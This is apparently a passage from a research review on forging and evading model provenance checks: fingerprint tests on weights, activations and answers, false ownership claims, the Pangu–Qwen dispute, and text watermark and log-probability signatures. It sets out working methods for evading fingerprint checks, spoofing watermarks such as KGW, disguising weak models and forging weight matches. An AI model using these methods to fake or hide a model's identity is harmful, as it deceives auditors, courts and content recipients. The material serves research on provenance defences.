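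Many of the published schemes did not mention commitments or timestamps. The researchers added them to attack the strongest version of each scheme. A timestamp stops older attacks that require the suspect's model, such as adding a new mark to it or searching it for inputs that happen to work as triggers.

The new attack needs no access to the suspect's model, which may not exist yet. It uses adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a model to make a mistake. To make a model $F$ give the wrong label $y'$ to a picture $x$, the attacker looks for the change $r$ that minimises

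$$L(F(x + r), y') + \alpha \lVert r \rVert$$

The first term is small when the model gives the wrong label, and the second keeps the change hard to see. Models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, so a picture made to fool one may fool others the attacker has never seen.

A dishonest accuser trains a model and crafts pictures that should mislead any model built for the same task. It registers the pictures and the expected wrong answers as its triggers, with a timestamp. When a competitor releases a model, the accuser asks the judge to run the test, and the competitor's model gives the registered wrong answers. The timestamp is genuine, but it does not prove that only copies of the accuser's model give those answers.

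Liu and Zhang surveyed 16 schemes and found that all fit the general procedure. They attacked five, three that rely on planted marks (Adi, EWE and DAWN) and two that plant nothing (Lukas and DI). They made false ownership claims against models trained on two standard image datasets and against the model behind Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. In realistic configurations, the claims succeeded under all five schemes and against all of the models.

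The judge could try to prevent this by raising the threshold. Suppose independent models match 5 to 15% of the answers on honest triggers, and stolen copies match 70 to 95%. A judge who sets the threshold at 15%, the highest score of an independent model, will catch nearly every thief but will also convict anyone whose model matches 20% of a crafted set of triggers. A threshold at 70%, the lowest score of a stolen copy, is much harder for a false accuser to reach, but a thief can escape it by altering the copy a little. The researchers thought a threshold between the two was the most sensible choice. But any such threshold is based on honest triggers, so it is a poor guide to how models will score on triggers crafted to transfer.

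The judge could also try the accuser's triggers on models that certainly do not derive from the accuser's, and reject any triggers that also work on those models. This requires good independent models for the same task, which are hard to find when only a few companies can build one. Liu and Zhang concluded that preventing false claims under the general procedure is as hard as preventing adversarial examples from transferring, a problem researchers had not solved after a decade of work.

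### Asking for a specific answer

Some fingerprint tests compare how two models respond to the same inputs, rather than looking for wrong answers. *FIT-Print* showed that an accuser can cheat on these tests by registering abnormally easy pictures, the reverse of the attack above, which used pictures that fool every model. All competent models classify the easy pictures correctly and with great confidence, so their responses look alike.

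The researchers made such pictures with one simple adjustment and tried them on three published tests, ModelDiff, Zest and SAC. The table gives the average distance from the accuser's model, where a smaller distance suggests copying.

| Test and subject of the pictures | Independent models, ordinary inputs | Independent models, crafted inputs | Models really derived from the accuser's |
|---|---|---|---|
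| ModelDiff, dogs | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| ModelDiff, flowers | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| Zest, dogs | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| Zest, flowers | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| SAC, dogs | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| SAC, flowers | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.081 |

The attack clearly defeats ModelDiff, since it makes independent models look more like copies than real copies do. SAC hardly separates the two groups even without the attack. The result for Zest is less clear, because the independent models are still 20 to 36% further away than the average real copy. Whether the judge would rule that they are copies depends on how far above that average the threshold has to be to detect most real copies.

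The proposed remedy requires the developer to register a target list of +1s and −1s, then alter its test inputs until the signs of its own model's measurements match the list. The judge compares the suspect's model with this target instead of with the accuser's model. Easy pictures do not help a false accuser, because models that agree with each other on them will not reproduce a particular list. If an unrelated model's signs were like coin tosses, it would match a target of 30 signs about once in a billion tries.

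That figure covers only accidents. An accuser could still search for inputs that push many models towards the same target, much as Liu and Zhang pushed them towards the same wrong label. In the researchers' tests on image classifiers, two versions of the method blocked every false claim, raised no false alarms on independent models and recognised every model derived from the original. They also report that the method resisted adaptive attacks, though they designed those attacks themselves. The main versions need the suspect's model to return numerical scores, which many commercial services hide.

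### The accused developer's own evidence

A developer facing a false ownership claim cannot use timestamps to refute it, because the accuser registered first. The developer's best evidence is a training log that runs from random starting weights to the finished model. If the log is genuine, the model cannot be a copy of the accuser's.

A real thief would offer a forged log for the same reason. Requiring developers to commit to each checkpoint during training would not expose a thief who registered invented checkpoints over several months before releasing the stolen model. The judge would still have to rerun parts of the log, with a tolerance tight enough to distinguish real training from checkpoints placed along a straight line.

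## Fingerprints in model weights and behaviour meet adaptive attackers (2025 to 2026)

An accuser can rarely obtain the other developer's training log, so most disputes about copying depend on evidence from the finished models. An examiner can compare two models' weights, their internal activity as they process the same text, or their answers to the same questions. Researchers have tested these methods mainly against thieves who hide a real relationship between models, and much less against forgers who invent one.

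### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the simplest test of whether two models are related is to write each model's weights as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity of the lists. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

A thief can defeat this test without any training. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small components that each compute one number, and their order is arbitrary. Shuffling the units and rearranging their connections accordingly leaves the model's answers unchanged, but the two lists no longer match. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that shuffling two models this way reduced their similarity to the originals to 0.09 and 0.04. HuRef, a 2024 method, compares products of weight matrices in which the shuffle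 cancels out, so its score stayed at 1.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned the order of the units into evidence. Chance decides the order when training starts, and further training preserves it. In two models with separate random starts, unit 17 of one has no special connection with unit 17 of the other. The test pairs each unit with a similar unit in the other model, choosing the best pairing overall, and checks whether partners sit in the same position:

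$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2 - 1)}$$

Here $h$ is the number of units and $\pi(i)$ is the position of unit $i$'s partner. The result is 1 if every unit has the same position as its partner and close to 0 for unrelated models. It converts into a p-value, the chance that two independent models would line up at least this well.

Zhu and colleagues ran their independence test on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, and all 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One of these models, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens after starting from Llama 2's weights, and its HuRef score in Tang and colleagues' tests was only 0.016. The independence test also showed that Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, was derived from Llama 2.

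Shuffling defeats this test too, so Zhu and colleagues built a second one that aligns the units before comparing them. Its output is no longer an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 independent pairs and stayed near zero for related pairs, even after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch. The second test can also show which parts of a model came from elsewhere.

A thief can go beyond shuffling and rotate a model's whole internal coordinate system. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, look for such changes in the embeddings, the lists of $n$ numbers with which a model represents each token. They find the rotation that best carries one model's embeddings onto the other's and measure how close it is to a plain reordering. The score $c$ is at most $n$, and they estimate the p-value as

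$$p \approx n!\, e^{-c^2/2}$$

In one trial, Zhang and Goldstein gave a small Qwen model a new vocabulary, erased its embeddings and trained it on 12 billion tokens. With $n = 896$, the score against the original reached 326, for a p-value of about $10^{-20{,}800}$. The new embeddings had taken their orientation from the layers around them. Adding random noise did not hide a model either. When the noise was as large as the embeddings, the models scored close to chance on a standard exam, but $c$ was still above 99% of its maximum. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of transformations might escape their test.

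*SELF* (2025) uses singular values and eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches its inputs. These values barely changed when the researchers reordered a model or altered its attention weights without noticeably affecting its output.

### Comparing what happens inside

Other tests run both models on the same texts and compare their activations, the numbers that the hidden units produce. REEF, for example, uses 200 texts and CKA, a similarity measure that doesn't depend on the order of the units.

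REEF's weakness is false matches. Across 672 pairs of unrelated models, Tang and colleagues found an average REEF score of 0.73, and every pair scored above the usual threshold of 0.5. Part of the problem is statistical, since with 200 texts and 8,192 units CKA gives 0.976 even for random numbers. But after they corrected for this, seven unrelated models still averaged 0.69. The same seven designs with random weights averaged 0.46, so training on similar text seems to make models' internal representations more alike. *FNF* (2026) also reports high CKA scores for clearly unrelated models. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more related models. In Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark, REEF found 63% of related pairs at a false-match rate of 1%, and HuRef found 94%.

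Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use a narrower internal signal. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal shows up as a consistent direction in the activations. At each layer $\ell$, Xu and Sheng subtract the average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones and scale the result to length 1:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

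The method averages these refusal vectors over the middle layers and compares models by cosine similarity. It assigned all 76 derived models to the right one of six families. The test was weaker on pruned models (those with some weights deleted), which scored about 0.3 against their relatives. After attacks that strip out the refusal training, the score fell to about 0.5, still far above the near-zero scores of unrelated models.

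Tang and colleagues' own test, TrFP, follows how a text's internal representation changes from layer to layer. If $h_l$ is the list of activations entering layer $l$, the main measurement is the relative size of the change:

$$\rho_l = \frac{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}$$

Two further measurements record how much $\rho$ has changed since the previous layer and how far the representation has moved from its start. All three use only lengths, so reordering or rotating the coordinates does not change them. At a threshold of 0.5, TrFP separated all 98 related pairs from all 672 unrelated ones.

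### Asking questions from outside

All these tests require a copy of the model or access to its activations. If a suspect offers only a chat service, the owner has to rely on its answers.

Some owners rely on planted secret questions, which do not always survive ordinary use of the model. Xu and Sheng tried two such schemes on 48 derived models, a mix that included fine-tuned, quantized and merged ones, and got the secret answers 52% and 58% of the time. (Quantizing a model stores its weights with fewer digits, and merging combines the weights of several models.)

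Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RAFP*, search for strings of unlikely characters to which the model already gives a stable answer, instead of planting a fingerprint. Fine-tuning mostly adjusts behaviour on ordinary language, so answers to gibberish should change little. The owner publishes hashes of the question-and-answer pairs before releasing the model and reveals a pair only to prove a claim. All nine public descendants of Llama 2 7B tested reproduced between 20 and 100% of the answers, and five unrelated models reproduced none.

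The table collects results after common changes. The first four rows are similarity scores, and the last is the share of answers that survived.

| Test | After fine-tuning | After quantization | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.51 to 1.00 | Not possible | 1.00 |
| HuRef | 0.02 to 1.00 | 0.01 to 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.95 |
| Refusal vectors | 0.68 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.67 to 0.79 |
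| TrFP | 1.00 | 0.83 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.81 |
| RAFP | 93 to 100% | High at 8 bits per weight, much lower at 4 | No result |

### Attacks on tests that rely on answers

Honest users make most of these changes anyway. Nasery and colleagues studied what happens when the company running a stolen model wants to defeat the test. Their attacker knows how the scheme works but not the owner's secret questions. It must keep the model useful and cannot use a second model of equal quality. They attacked ten schemes, on Llama and Qwen models of about 1 and 8 billion weights, and counted how many of the owner's checks failed.

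Seven of the schemes check for particular words in the answer. The attacker can steer the model away from its most likely first words, but doing so for every customer lowers the quality of the answers. A model that has memorised a secret answer is usually far more confident about it than about ordinary text, so the attacker can limit the steering to cases where confidence is suspiciously high. Every check failed in six of the schemes, and 94% failed in the seventh, EditMF. For one scheme, Instructional Fingerprinting, complete evasion reduced the model's average benchmark performance by less than 5%. The owner cannot solve this by training the secret answers in more weakly, because fine-tuning then erases them.

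Two other schemes, ProFLingo and RoFL (an earlier version of RAFP), use strings of near-random characters as questions. A service can use a small language model to detect these unnatural strings and refuse to answer them. This filtering made all the fingerprint checks fail, with almost no effect on real customers. Tsai and colleagues later searched for more natural strings. A filter that had rejected all their original questions rejected only 10 to 20% of the new ones, but the share of answers that survived fine-tuning fell from 100% to between 60 and 80%.

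The tenth scheme watermarks the model's answers on chosen subjects, such as medicine. The watermark leaked into about 35% of texts on other subjects, so the attacker could learn part of it and suppress it. This attack was the least successful and made 65% of checks fail.

Tests that classify a model by its writing style have a different weakness, because a second model can rewrite the answers. When *AttnDiff* (2026) tried this against one such test, LLMmap, the similarity score for Llemma fell from 0.89 to between 0.72 and 0.74, while the score for another model, CodeLlama, hardly changed.

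### When the method is public and the prompts are private

Tang and colleagues tested TrFP against an attacker who knows everything except the owner's 200 prompts, which came from a collection about toxic language. The attacker chose 200 other prompts from a public set of factual questions and fine-tuned the stolen model to lower its TrFP score on them while keeping the model useful.

The score fell almost to −1, the opposite of a match, on the attacker's prompts, but stayed above 0.5 throughout on the owner's private prompts. Strengthening the attack made the model much worse and barely lowered the score on the owner's prompts any further.

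This result supports keeping test material private, much as Alice's uncompressed photographs protected her from Eve. But it comes from only one experiment, with two models and 1,000 training steps, in which the attacker had guessed the wrong kind of prompt. The owner's collection is public, and an attacker who trained on several such collections might do better. Investigators also lose that privacy whenever they have to reveal their prompts in court.

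### What "unforgeable" means for RAFP

Tsai and colleagues describe their fingerprints as unforgeable. They assume that a forger writes a random question and guesses the model's answer. If the answer has nine tokens and each could be any of 2,000, the chance of guessing it is $1/2000^9$, or about $2 \times 10^{-30}$.

That calculation leaves out a forger who can use the model, ask it a strange question and read the answer. This gives a valid pair with no guessing, so the $10^{-30}$ offers no protection against this forger. The pair would still not establish ownership, because the true owner's hashes have an earlier timestamp.

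It also doesn't describe a forger who wants to give the fingerprint to another model. If the owner has revealed a pair, the forger can train any model to repeat it, so the owner can use each pair in only one public dispute. If the pairs are still secret, the forger can use the victim's weights to generate thousands of similar strings and answers, and train its own model on them. No one has tested whether that model would then answer the owner's unseen questions correctly. This should be difficult, because the strings have little in common.

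Tsai and colleagues also consider a more capable attacker who can defeat the timestamp as well. The attacker publishes a strange question and answer on the web, registers a hash of them, and waits for a developer to train on the page. The developer's model then gives the registered answer, and the attacker can claim ownership with the earlier date. In a simulation, the attack needed relatively few repetitions in the training data, even for a fingerprint 54 tokens long. As defences, they suggest longer fingerprints and stricter removal of duplicate training text.

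### Which studies test forgery?

Almost all of this work is about removing fingerprints. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), which proposes a newer kind of planted question, likewise considers an attacker who erases the fingerprint or filters out the owner's queries.

| Work | What the attacker does | Removal or transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Reorders units, retrains layers | Removal |
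| Zhang and Goldstein | Adds noise, changes the vocabulary | Removal |
| *SELF* | Reorders and transforms weights | Removal |
| Xu and Sheng | Strips out refusal training | Removal |
| Tang and colleagues | Reorders units, trains against the test | Removal |
| Nasery and colleagues | Filters questions, alters answers | Removal |
| Tsai and colleagues | Filters questions, guesses answers, plants training data | Removal and false claims |
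| Zhang and colleagues | Trains a weak model to pass as a strong one | Transplant |

Zhang and colleagues' attack, GhostPrint, fine-tunes a small part of the weak model on the strong model's answers. The forger also builds its own copy of the test, has the weak model write several answers to each question, and trains it on those that look most like the strong model's. The researchers tried the attack on three tests that use only a model's text output. LLMmap uses questions designed to reveal a model's identity, LLM-idiosyncrasies classifies the style of ordinary answers, and Model Equality Testing compares the statistics of two sets of answers. The table gives the share of trials in which each test accepted the weak model as the strong one, before and after this training.

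| Weak model and its disguise | LLMmap | LLM-idiosyncrasies | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | 12%, then 95% | 7%, then 59% | 7%, then 23% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4%, then 76% | 7%, then 71% | 33%, then 40% |
| Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium | 6%, then 80% | 29%, then 64% | 43%, then 60% |
| Gemma 2B as Qwen2 7B | 0%, then 0% | 1%, then 95% | 0%, then 33% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 7B | 0%, then 6% | 1%, then 97% | 0%, then 7% |

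Within a family, LLMmap accepted the disguised model nearly as often as the genuine strong models, which it accepted 81 to 92% of the time. The disguise failed on LLMmap between families and was weakest overall against Model Equality Testing. An auditor who required a pass on all three tests would probably catch most of these forgeries. Zhang and colleagues also combined disguises for all three tests in one model, and the disguises kept most of the success they had separately.

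The disguise did not make the weak models more capable, so a customer can detect them by testing their accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, the disguised Gemma 2B scored 9% and the real Gemma 7B scored 50%. In a sample of 30 problems, the real model should get about 15 right and the disguised one about three. The two Phi-3 models scored 78% and 86%, so telling them apart would take several hundred problems.

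### Forging a match in the weights

No one has run a comparable experiment on the weight-based tests, but their formulas show where a forger might start. The symmetries that let a thief hide a copy can also make unrelated models appear to match.

The p-value from Zhu and colleagues' exact test is valid if the second model is independent of the first. A forger who has both models can pair their units exactly as the test does, then reorder the units in the forger's own model so that each has the same position as its match in the other. This doesn't change the model's outputs. When an examiner runs the test, all the paired positions match, so $r$ is 1 and the p-value is practically zero. This works even if the paired units are very dissimilar, because the formula uses only their positions.

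Zhang and Goldstein's embedding score has the same gap. If two models have the same $n$ and share enough vocabulary, a forger can rotate one so that the best rotation between their embeddings is the identity. The score is then at its maximum, $c = n$. For $n = 896$ this gives a p-value of about $10^{-172{,}000}$, far smaller than the $10^{-20{,}800}$ for the genuine derivative in their experiment. A refusal vector is even easier to forge, because the forger has to align only one direction.

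A p-value that small rules out coincidence, but it does not rule out a forger who arranged the match. Such forgeries should still be easy to expose, because an examiner can check how closely the weights themselves agree after alignment, and those of unrelated models will agree poorly. Zhang and Goldstein's full procedure also checks the other weight matrices, and one rotation cannot make them all fit. Zhu and colleagues' second test does its own alignment, so reordering alone should not affect it. None of the three studies reports trying such a forgery, so neither the attack nor these defences have a measured success rate.

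TrFP and *SELF* measure quantities that reordering and rotation do not change, so a forger would have to make more substantial changes to the model. For Llama 2 7B, a TrFP fingerprint contains only 19,200 numbers, while the forger can adjust about 7 billion weights. A forger who knew the prompts could probably match the target, given how easily Tang and colleagues drove the score the other way. If the prompts were private, the match might hold only on the forger's own prompts. Nobody has tested such a forgery either.

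A forger can also copy whole layers from an open model, but copied layers are easy to trace. The developers of SOLAR-10.7B built it from the first 24 and last 24 layers of Mistral 7B, and Zhang and Goldstein recovered exactly that arrangement from the weights. Zhu and colleagues found the layers that StripedHyena-7B shares with Mistral 7B. A framed or disguised model assembled this way would match its supposed parent in only some layers. That pattern would give an examiner reason to investigate, but it would not prove forgery, because honest developers combine models too.

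The triangle test, which looks for noise left over from the forger's estimate, has no obvious counterpart for model fingerprints. Anyone who downloads an open model has its exact weights and doesn't need to estimate them, so a copy need not contain such noise. Training a model to imitate another's internal statistics might leave a different trace, but researchers have not yet looked for one.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

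In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it had expanded Qwen into a larger model with many specialised parts and trained it further. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the accusation within days. According to Reuters, the lab said its model was not based on further training of another company's model.

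The evidence was a simple fingerprint. Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output). Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, plotted it from the first layer to the last, and correlated the curves of different models. The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.87, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.97, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu's and Qwen's feed-forward layers, which make up most of the rest of each model, also looked similar. The method gave similar curves for several documented derivatives, including a Qwen model that Alibaba had upcycled itself.

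A correlation of 0.927 is high, but twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated ones reach it, and correlations within the Qwen family alone ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark gives better information about the method. At a false-match rate of 1%, the method found 99.2% of related pairs, a likelihood ratio of about 99. A match is therefore useful evidence about a pair that somebody already suspected, but much weaker evidence if it came from a search through many models.

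The fingerprint is also easy to change. Doubling a layer's query weights and halving its key weights changes two of the curves but not the model's answers, because the model uses only the product of the two sets of weights. Yoon and colleagues correct for a factor common to all layers, but not for one that varies between them. A thief could use this to hide a copy, and a forger could use it to make a model's curves look more like someone else's. Forgery is unlikely here, since Huawei published the weights itself and had nothing to gain by making them resemble Qwen's. The realistic explanations are derivation and coincidence.

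Zhang and Goldstein compared 25 models, including Pangu. They listed Pangu's origin as unclear, did not say whether it matched Qwen, and wrote that their method is "not designed to make direct accusations against any entity".

Both sets of weights are public, so anyone can look for stronger evidence than similar curves. If Huawei started from Qwen, individual units should still correspond in layer after layer, as they do in SOLAR and Mistral. Correspondence throughout the model would be very hard to explain as coincidence, but failing to find it would not fully clear Huawei, because Pangu's reported 13 trillion tokens of training would weaken the correspondence.

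## Forging the identity carried by a model's outputs (2024 to 2026)

Unlike Pangu and Qwen-2.5, the leading commercial models are available only as services, so an investigator has to work from their outputs, usually text and occasionally log-probabilities. Some providers watermark the text. Log-probabilities and writing style also carry unintended traces of the model. A forger can collect these outputs as an ordinary customer.

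### Learning a watermark by counting

In KGW, the most widely studied text watermark, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each token. The model then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, usually 2. This makes a green token $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as before relative to a red one. Where two words would otherwise be equally good, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. For a text of $T$ tokens, $g$ of them green, the detector computes

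$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the green share of the vocabulary. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of human writing contain about 100 green ones. A text with 112 passes a threshold that human writing passes 5% of the time.

A forger therefore needs only enough green words to tilt about 12 choices in 200, and can work without the key. The forger finds these words by looking for ones that are more common in watermarked text than in ordinary text. According to *MarkSec* (2026), a survey and test bench for watermark attacks, spoofing usually builds on this kind of theft.

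*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) recounts the main attacks, which date from 2024. Jovanović and co-workers made counting practical, learning enough of the green lists from watermarked text alone to forge the watermark or erase it. Gu and co-workers fine-tuned a model on watermarked text until it produced the watermark by itself. The "piggyback" attack of Pang and co-workers requires no learning. The forger inserts something false or harmful into a genuine watermarked text and leaves the rest unchanged.

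Carmona and colleagues then ran the two learning attacks and a simple counting attack of their own on text from two small open models. The counting attack used 200 watermarked texts, while the older attacks used between 5,000 and 12,000. Each forged text was 200 tokens long, and the researchers set each detector to accept 5% of unwatermarked text as watermarked. The table gives the success rate of the best forgery attack and the share of the watermark's signal that the most damaging edit destroyed, with the range across the two models.

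| Watermark | What selects the favoured words | Forgeries accepted | Signal lost to editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing (one fixed list) | 100% | 15 to 18% |
| KGW-1 | The previous token | 90 to 94% | 37 to 41% |
| SIR | The meaning of the text so far | 87 to 94% | 22 to 25% |
| KeyedLex | The grammar of the previous sentence | 33 to 56% | 53 to 60% |
| SynthID | The previous few tokens | 6 to 9% | 66 to 68% |
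| KGW-4 | The previous four tokens | 5 to 7% | 80 to 93% |

The forgers gained almost nothing against the last two, since 5% of texts pass by accident. KGW-1 and KGW-4 are the same scheme except for how many earlier tokens select the list of favoured tokens. About one in twenty English words is "the", so 200 texts of 200 tokens contain around 2,000 examples of how the key affects the token after "the". Most runs of four tokens appear at most once in a sample that size, too rarely for a forger to count which tokens tend to follow them.

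Later attacks need less data. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) reports an adaptive method that does as well with 2,000 watermarked texts as an earlier one did with 10,000. *RLSpoofer* (2026) trains a rewriter on pairs of human texts and their watermarked rewrites, so that the rewriter's word choices become more like those of watermarked text in general, without recovering the rule. It builds on evidence that even watermarks designed to leave word probabilities unchanged make text measurably different from human writing. If that holds for the SynthID family, a long context may protect it less well than the table suggests.

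KeyedLex is Carmona and colleagues' own design. Software labels each word of the previous sentence as a noun, verb and so on, and the mix of labels selects one of four secret lists for the next sentence. "The cat sat on the mat" and "The dog lay on the rug" select the same list. The detector scores each sentence against all four lists, so it can still find the mark after somebody has reworded the previous sentence. The researchers judge each watermark by its vulnerability to erasure or to forgery, whichever is worse, and KeyedLex does best on that measure. But forgery is more serious in a dispute over who wrote something, because it can put the blame on the wrong party, while erasure leaves an investigator without evidence. SynthID is much safer than KeyedLex against forgery.

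### How this differs from copying a camera's pattern

A camera forger averages noise residuals and a watermark forger counts words, but both rely on the content changing from sample to sample while the hidden pattern stays the same. A forger learns much more from a single observation of a watermark, since an 88% to 12% preference is easy to notice, while the PRNU shifts a pixel by only about half a percent. But a picture gives one observation of every pixel, whereas a text of 200 tokens gives at most 200 observations of lists that cover tens of thousands of words. Camera forgers have managed with a few dozen pictures, and watermark forgers have needed hundreds or thousands of texts.

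The defender also has more control, because a provider decides how often the pattern changes.

The triangle test may have a counterpart here. A forger who learned by counting knows which words the key favours after common phrases but has to guess after rare ones. Genuine text should follow the key after both kinds of phrase, wherever the model had a real choice of words, while a forgery should follow it mainly after common ones. A provider could look for that difference without finding the texts the forger had collected, which was Alice's biggest difficulty.

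### Watermarks in commercial use

Since August 2026, the EU has required AI providers to mark generated content, including text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of SynthID, which chooses between good candidate words using a key and the few preceding words instead of a random number. OpenAI has its own method, textGrain. Carmona and colleagues could test only the version of SynthID that Google has released, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's watermarks were not public.

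Even without forgery, a watermark match is useful but limited evidence. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for passages about psychology. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 80 for the shorter passages and 95 for the longer ones. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

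Access to the detector matters as much as the design. The forgers in the table could not check their drafts against the detector. With access, a forger who knew nothing about the key could write 100 sufficiently different versions of a message and, at a false-positive rate of 1%, have a 63% chance that at least one would pass by accident. OpenAI has limited its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, though it plans to release the technology as open source. Anthropic plans to offer detection through an API, and limiting how many texts each customer can check would slow this attack.

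None of this stops the piggyback attack, in which a forger adds one defamatory sentence to a long genuine answer and leaves most of the watermark in place. Anthropic expects some of the watermark to survive light editing. A forger can also ask Claude to translate a text. Claude chooses every word of the translation, so all of it carries the watermark. Anthropic says that a match means only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and that a match cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

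A digital signature covers the exact content of a file, so it would reveal an inserted sentence. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes signed metadata for images and how uploads, screenshots and format changes can strip it. Copied and pasted text has no metadata.

### A signature in the log-probabilities

Log-probabilities provide a stricter identifier than a statistical preference for certain words. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) showed in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that every list of log-probabilities from a typical model obeys an exact geometric rule, which differs from model to model.

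The rule comes from the last two steps of the computation. The model has summarised the text so far as a list $x$ of $d$ numbers. Nearly all current models first normalise this list, which in simplified form means dividing it by its own length:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

Whatever the prompt was, $\hat{x}$ has length 1, so it lies on the surface of a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The model then multiplies each entry by a fixed number from a list $\gamma$ (unrelated to the green share above), adds another fixed list $\beta$, and multiplies by the final weight matrix $W$ to get one score for every token:

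$$z = W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. These operations stretch, rotate and shift the sphere into an ellipse (strictly, an ellipsoid). Every list of scores the model can produce lies on that surface.

For example, suppose a toy model has $d = 2$, and its last layer triples the first number and leaves the second alone. Its outputs then satisfy $(z_1/3)^2 + z_2^2 = 1$. The output (1.8, 0.8) satisfies this equation, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If another model's last layer doubles the first number instead, the left side of its equation is 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45 for the same output, so the output did not come from that model. Two ellipses can cross, but an output is extremely unlikely to fall on a crossing.

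Services return log-probabilities, not scores. To convert one into the other, the model subtracts the same amount from every score, and a verifier can cancel this by subtracting the average from each list. Writing $C$ for that subtraction and $\ell$ for the log-probabilities, the verifier undoes the last layer and checks the length of the result:

$$\left\lVert \frac{(CW)^{+} C\ell - \beta}{\gamma} \right\rVert = 1$$

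The plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which reverses the multiplication by $CW$. The verifier needs only the last layer and the log-probabilities for a single next token, not the prompt or the rest of the model.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B. The model that had produced an output always came closest to passing the check, by several orders of magnitude. The check also distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from a checkpoint saved just before it.

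### The cost of copying an ellipse

An older signature from the same research group is easy to forge. A model with a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of $d$ = 4,096 produces scores that can vary in only 4,096 independent directions. A forger can work out those directions from about 4,096 outputs and then invent new lists of scores that fit them.

An ellipse has many more unknowns. The general equation for a surface of this type is

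$$\sum_{i \le j} Q_{ij} x_i x_j + \sum_i P_i x_i = 1$$

which contains $d(d+3)/2$ unknown numbers. In two dimensions that is 5, so five points fix the curve. For $d$ = 4,096, the hidden size of Llama 3 8B, it is 8,394,752. Each output supplies one equation, so the forger needs about 8.4 million outputs. With fewer, many different ellipses generally fit the data, and the forger has no way to tell which new points lie on the right one.

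Solving $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns by the standard method takes roughly $n^3$ operations, here about $6 \times 10^{20}$. Finlayson and colleagues timed their fitting program on 64 processors in up to 256 dimensions. Extrapolating from those timings, they estimated that fitting a typical model with 70 billion weights would take thousands of years, but warned that the figure is only a rough guide.

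Much of that time is due to the machine used. The largest supercomputers perform more than $10^{18}$ operations a second. The table lists the researchers' figures for outputs and API charges, based on OpenAI's prices in September 2025, alongside the time a single direct solution would take at that speed.

| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | API charges | Time at $10^{18}$ operations a second |
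|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 | 2 seconds |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | At most 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 | 21 minutes |
| A 70-billion-weight model at gpt-4-turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million | 10 hours |

For $d$ = 4,096, the solution would take 10 minutes at this speed, or a week on a machine a thousand times slower. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations would train a model with one billion weights on 100 billion tokens, which an AI company would consider a small experiment.

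A real attack would be harder. The full set of equations for $d$ = 4,096 takes up about 560 terabytes at eight bytes per number, which would fill the memory of some 7,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The program has to repeat parts of the calculation, and its data is imperfect because real normalisation includes a small constant that leaves every output slightly inside the ellipse. Approximate methods that might have saved time ruined the accuracy. The researchers recovered an ellipse accurately from a model with $d$ = 64, and increasing $d$ to 4,096 multiplies the work by about 70 billion.

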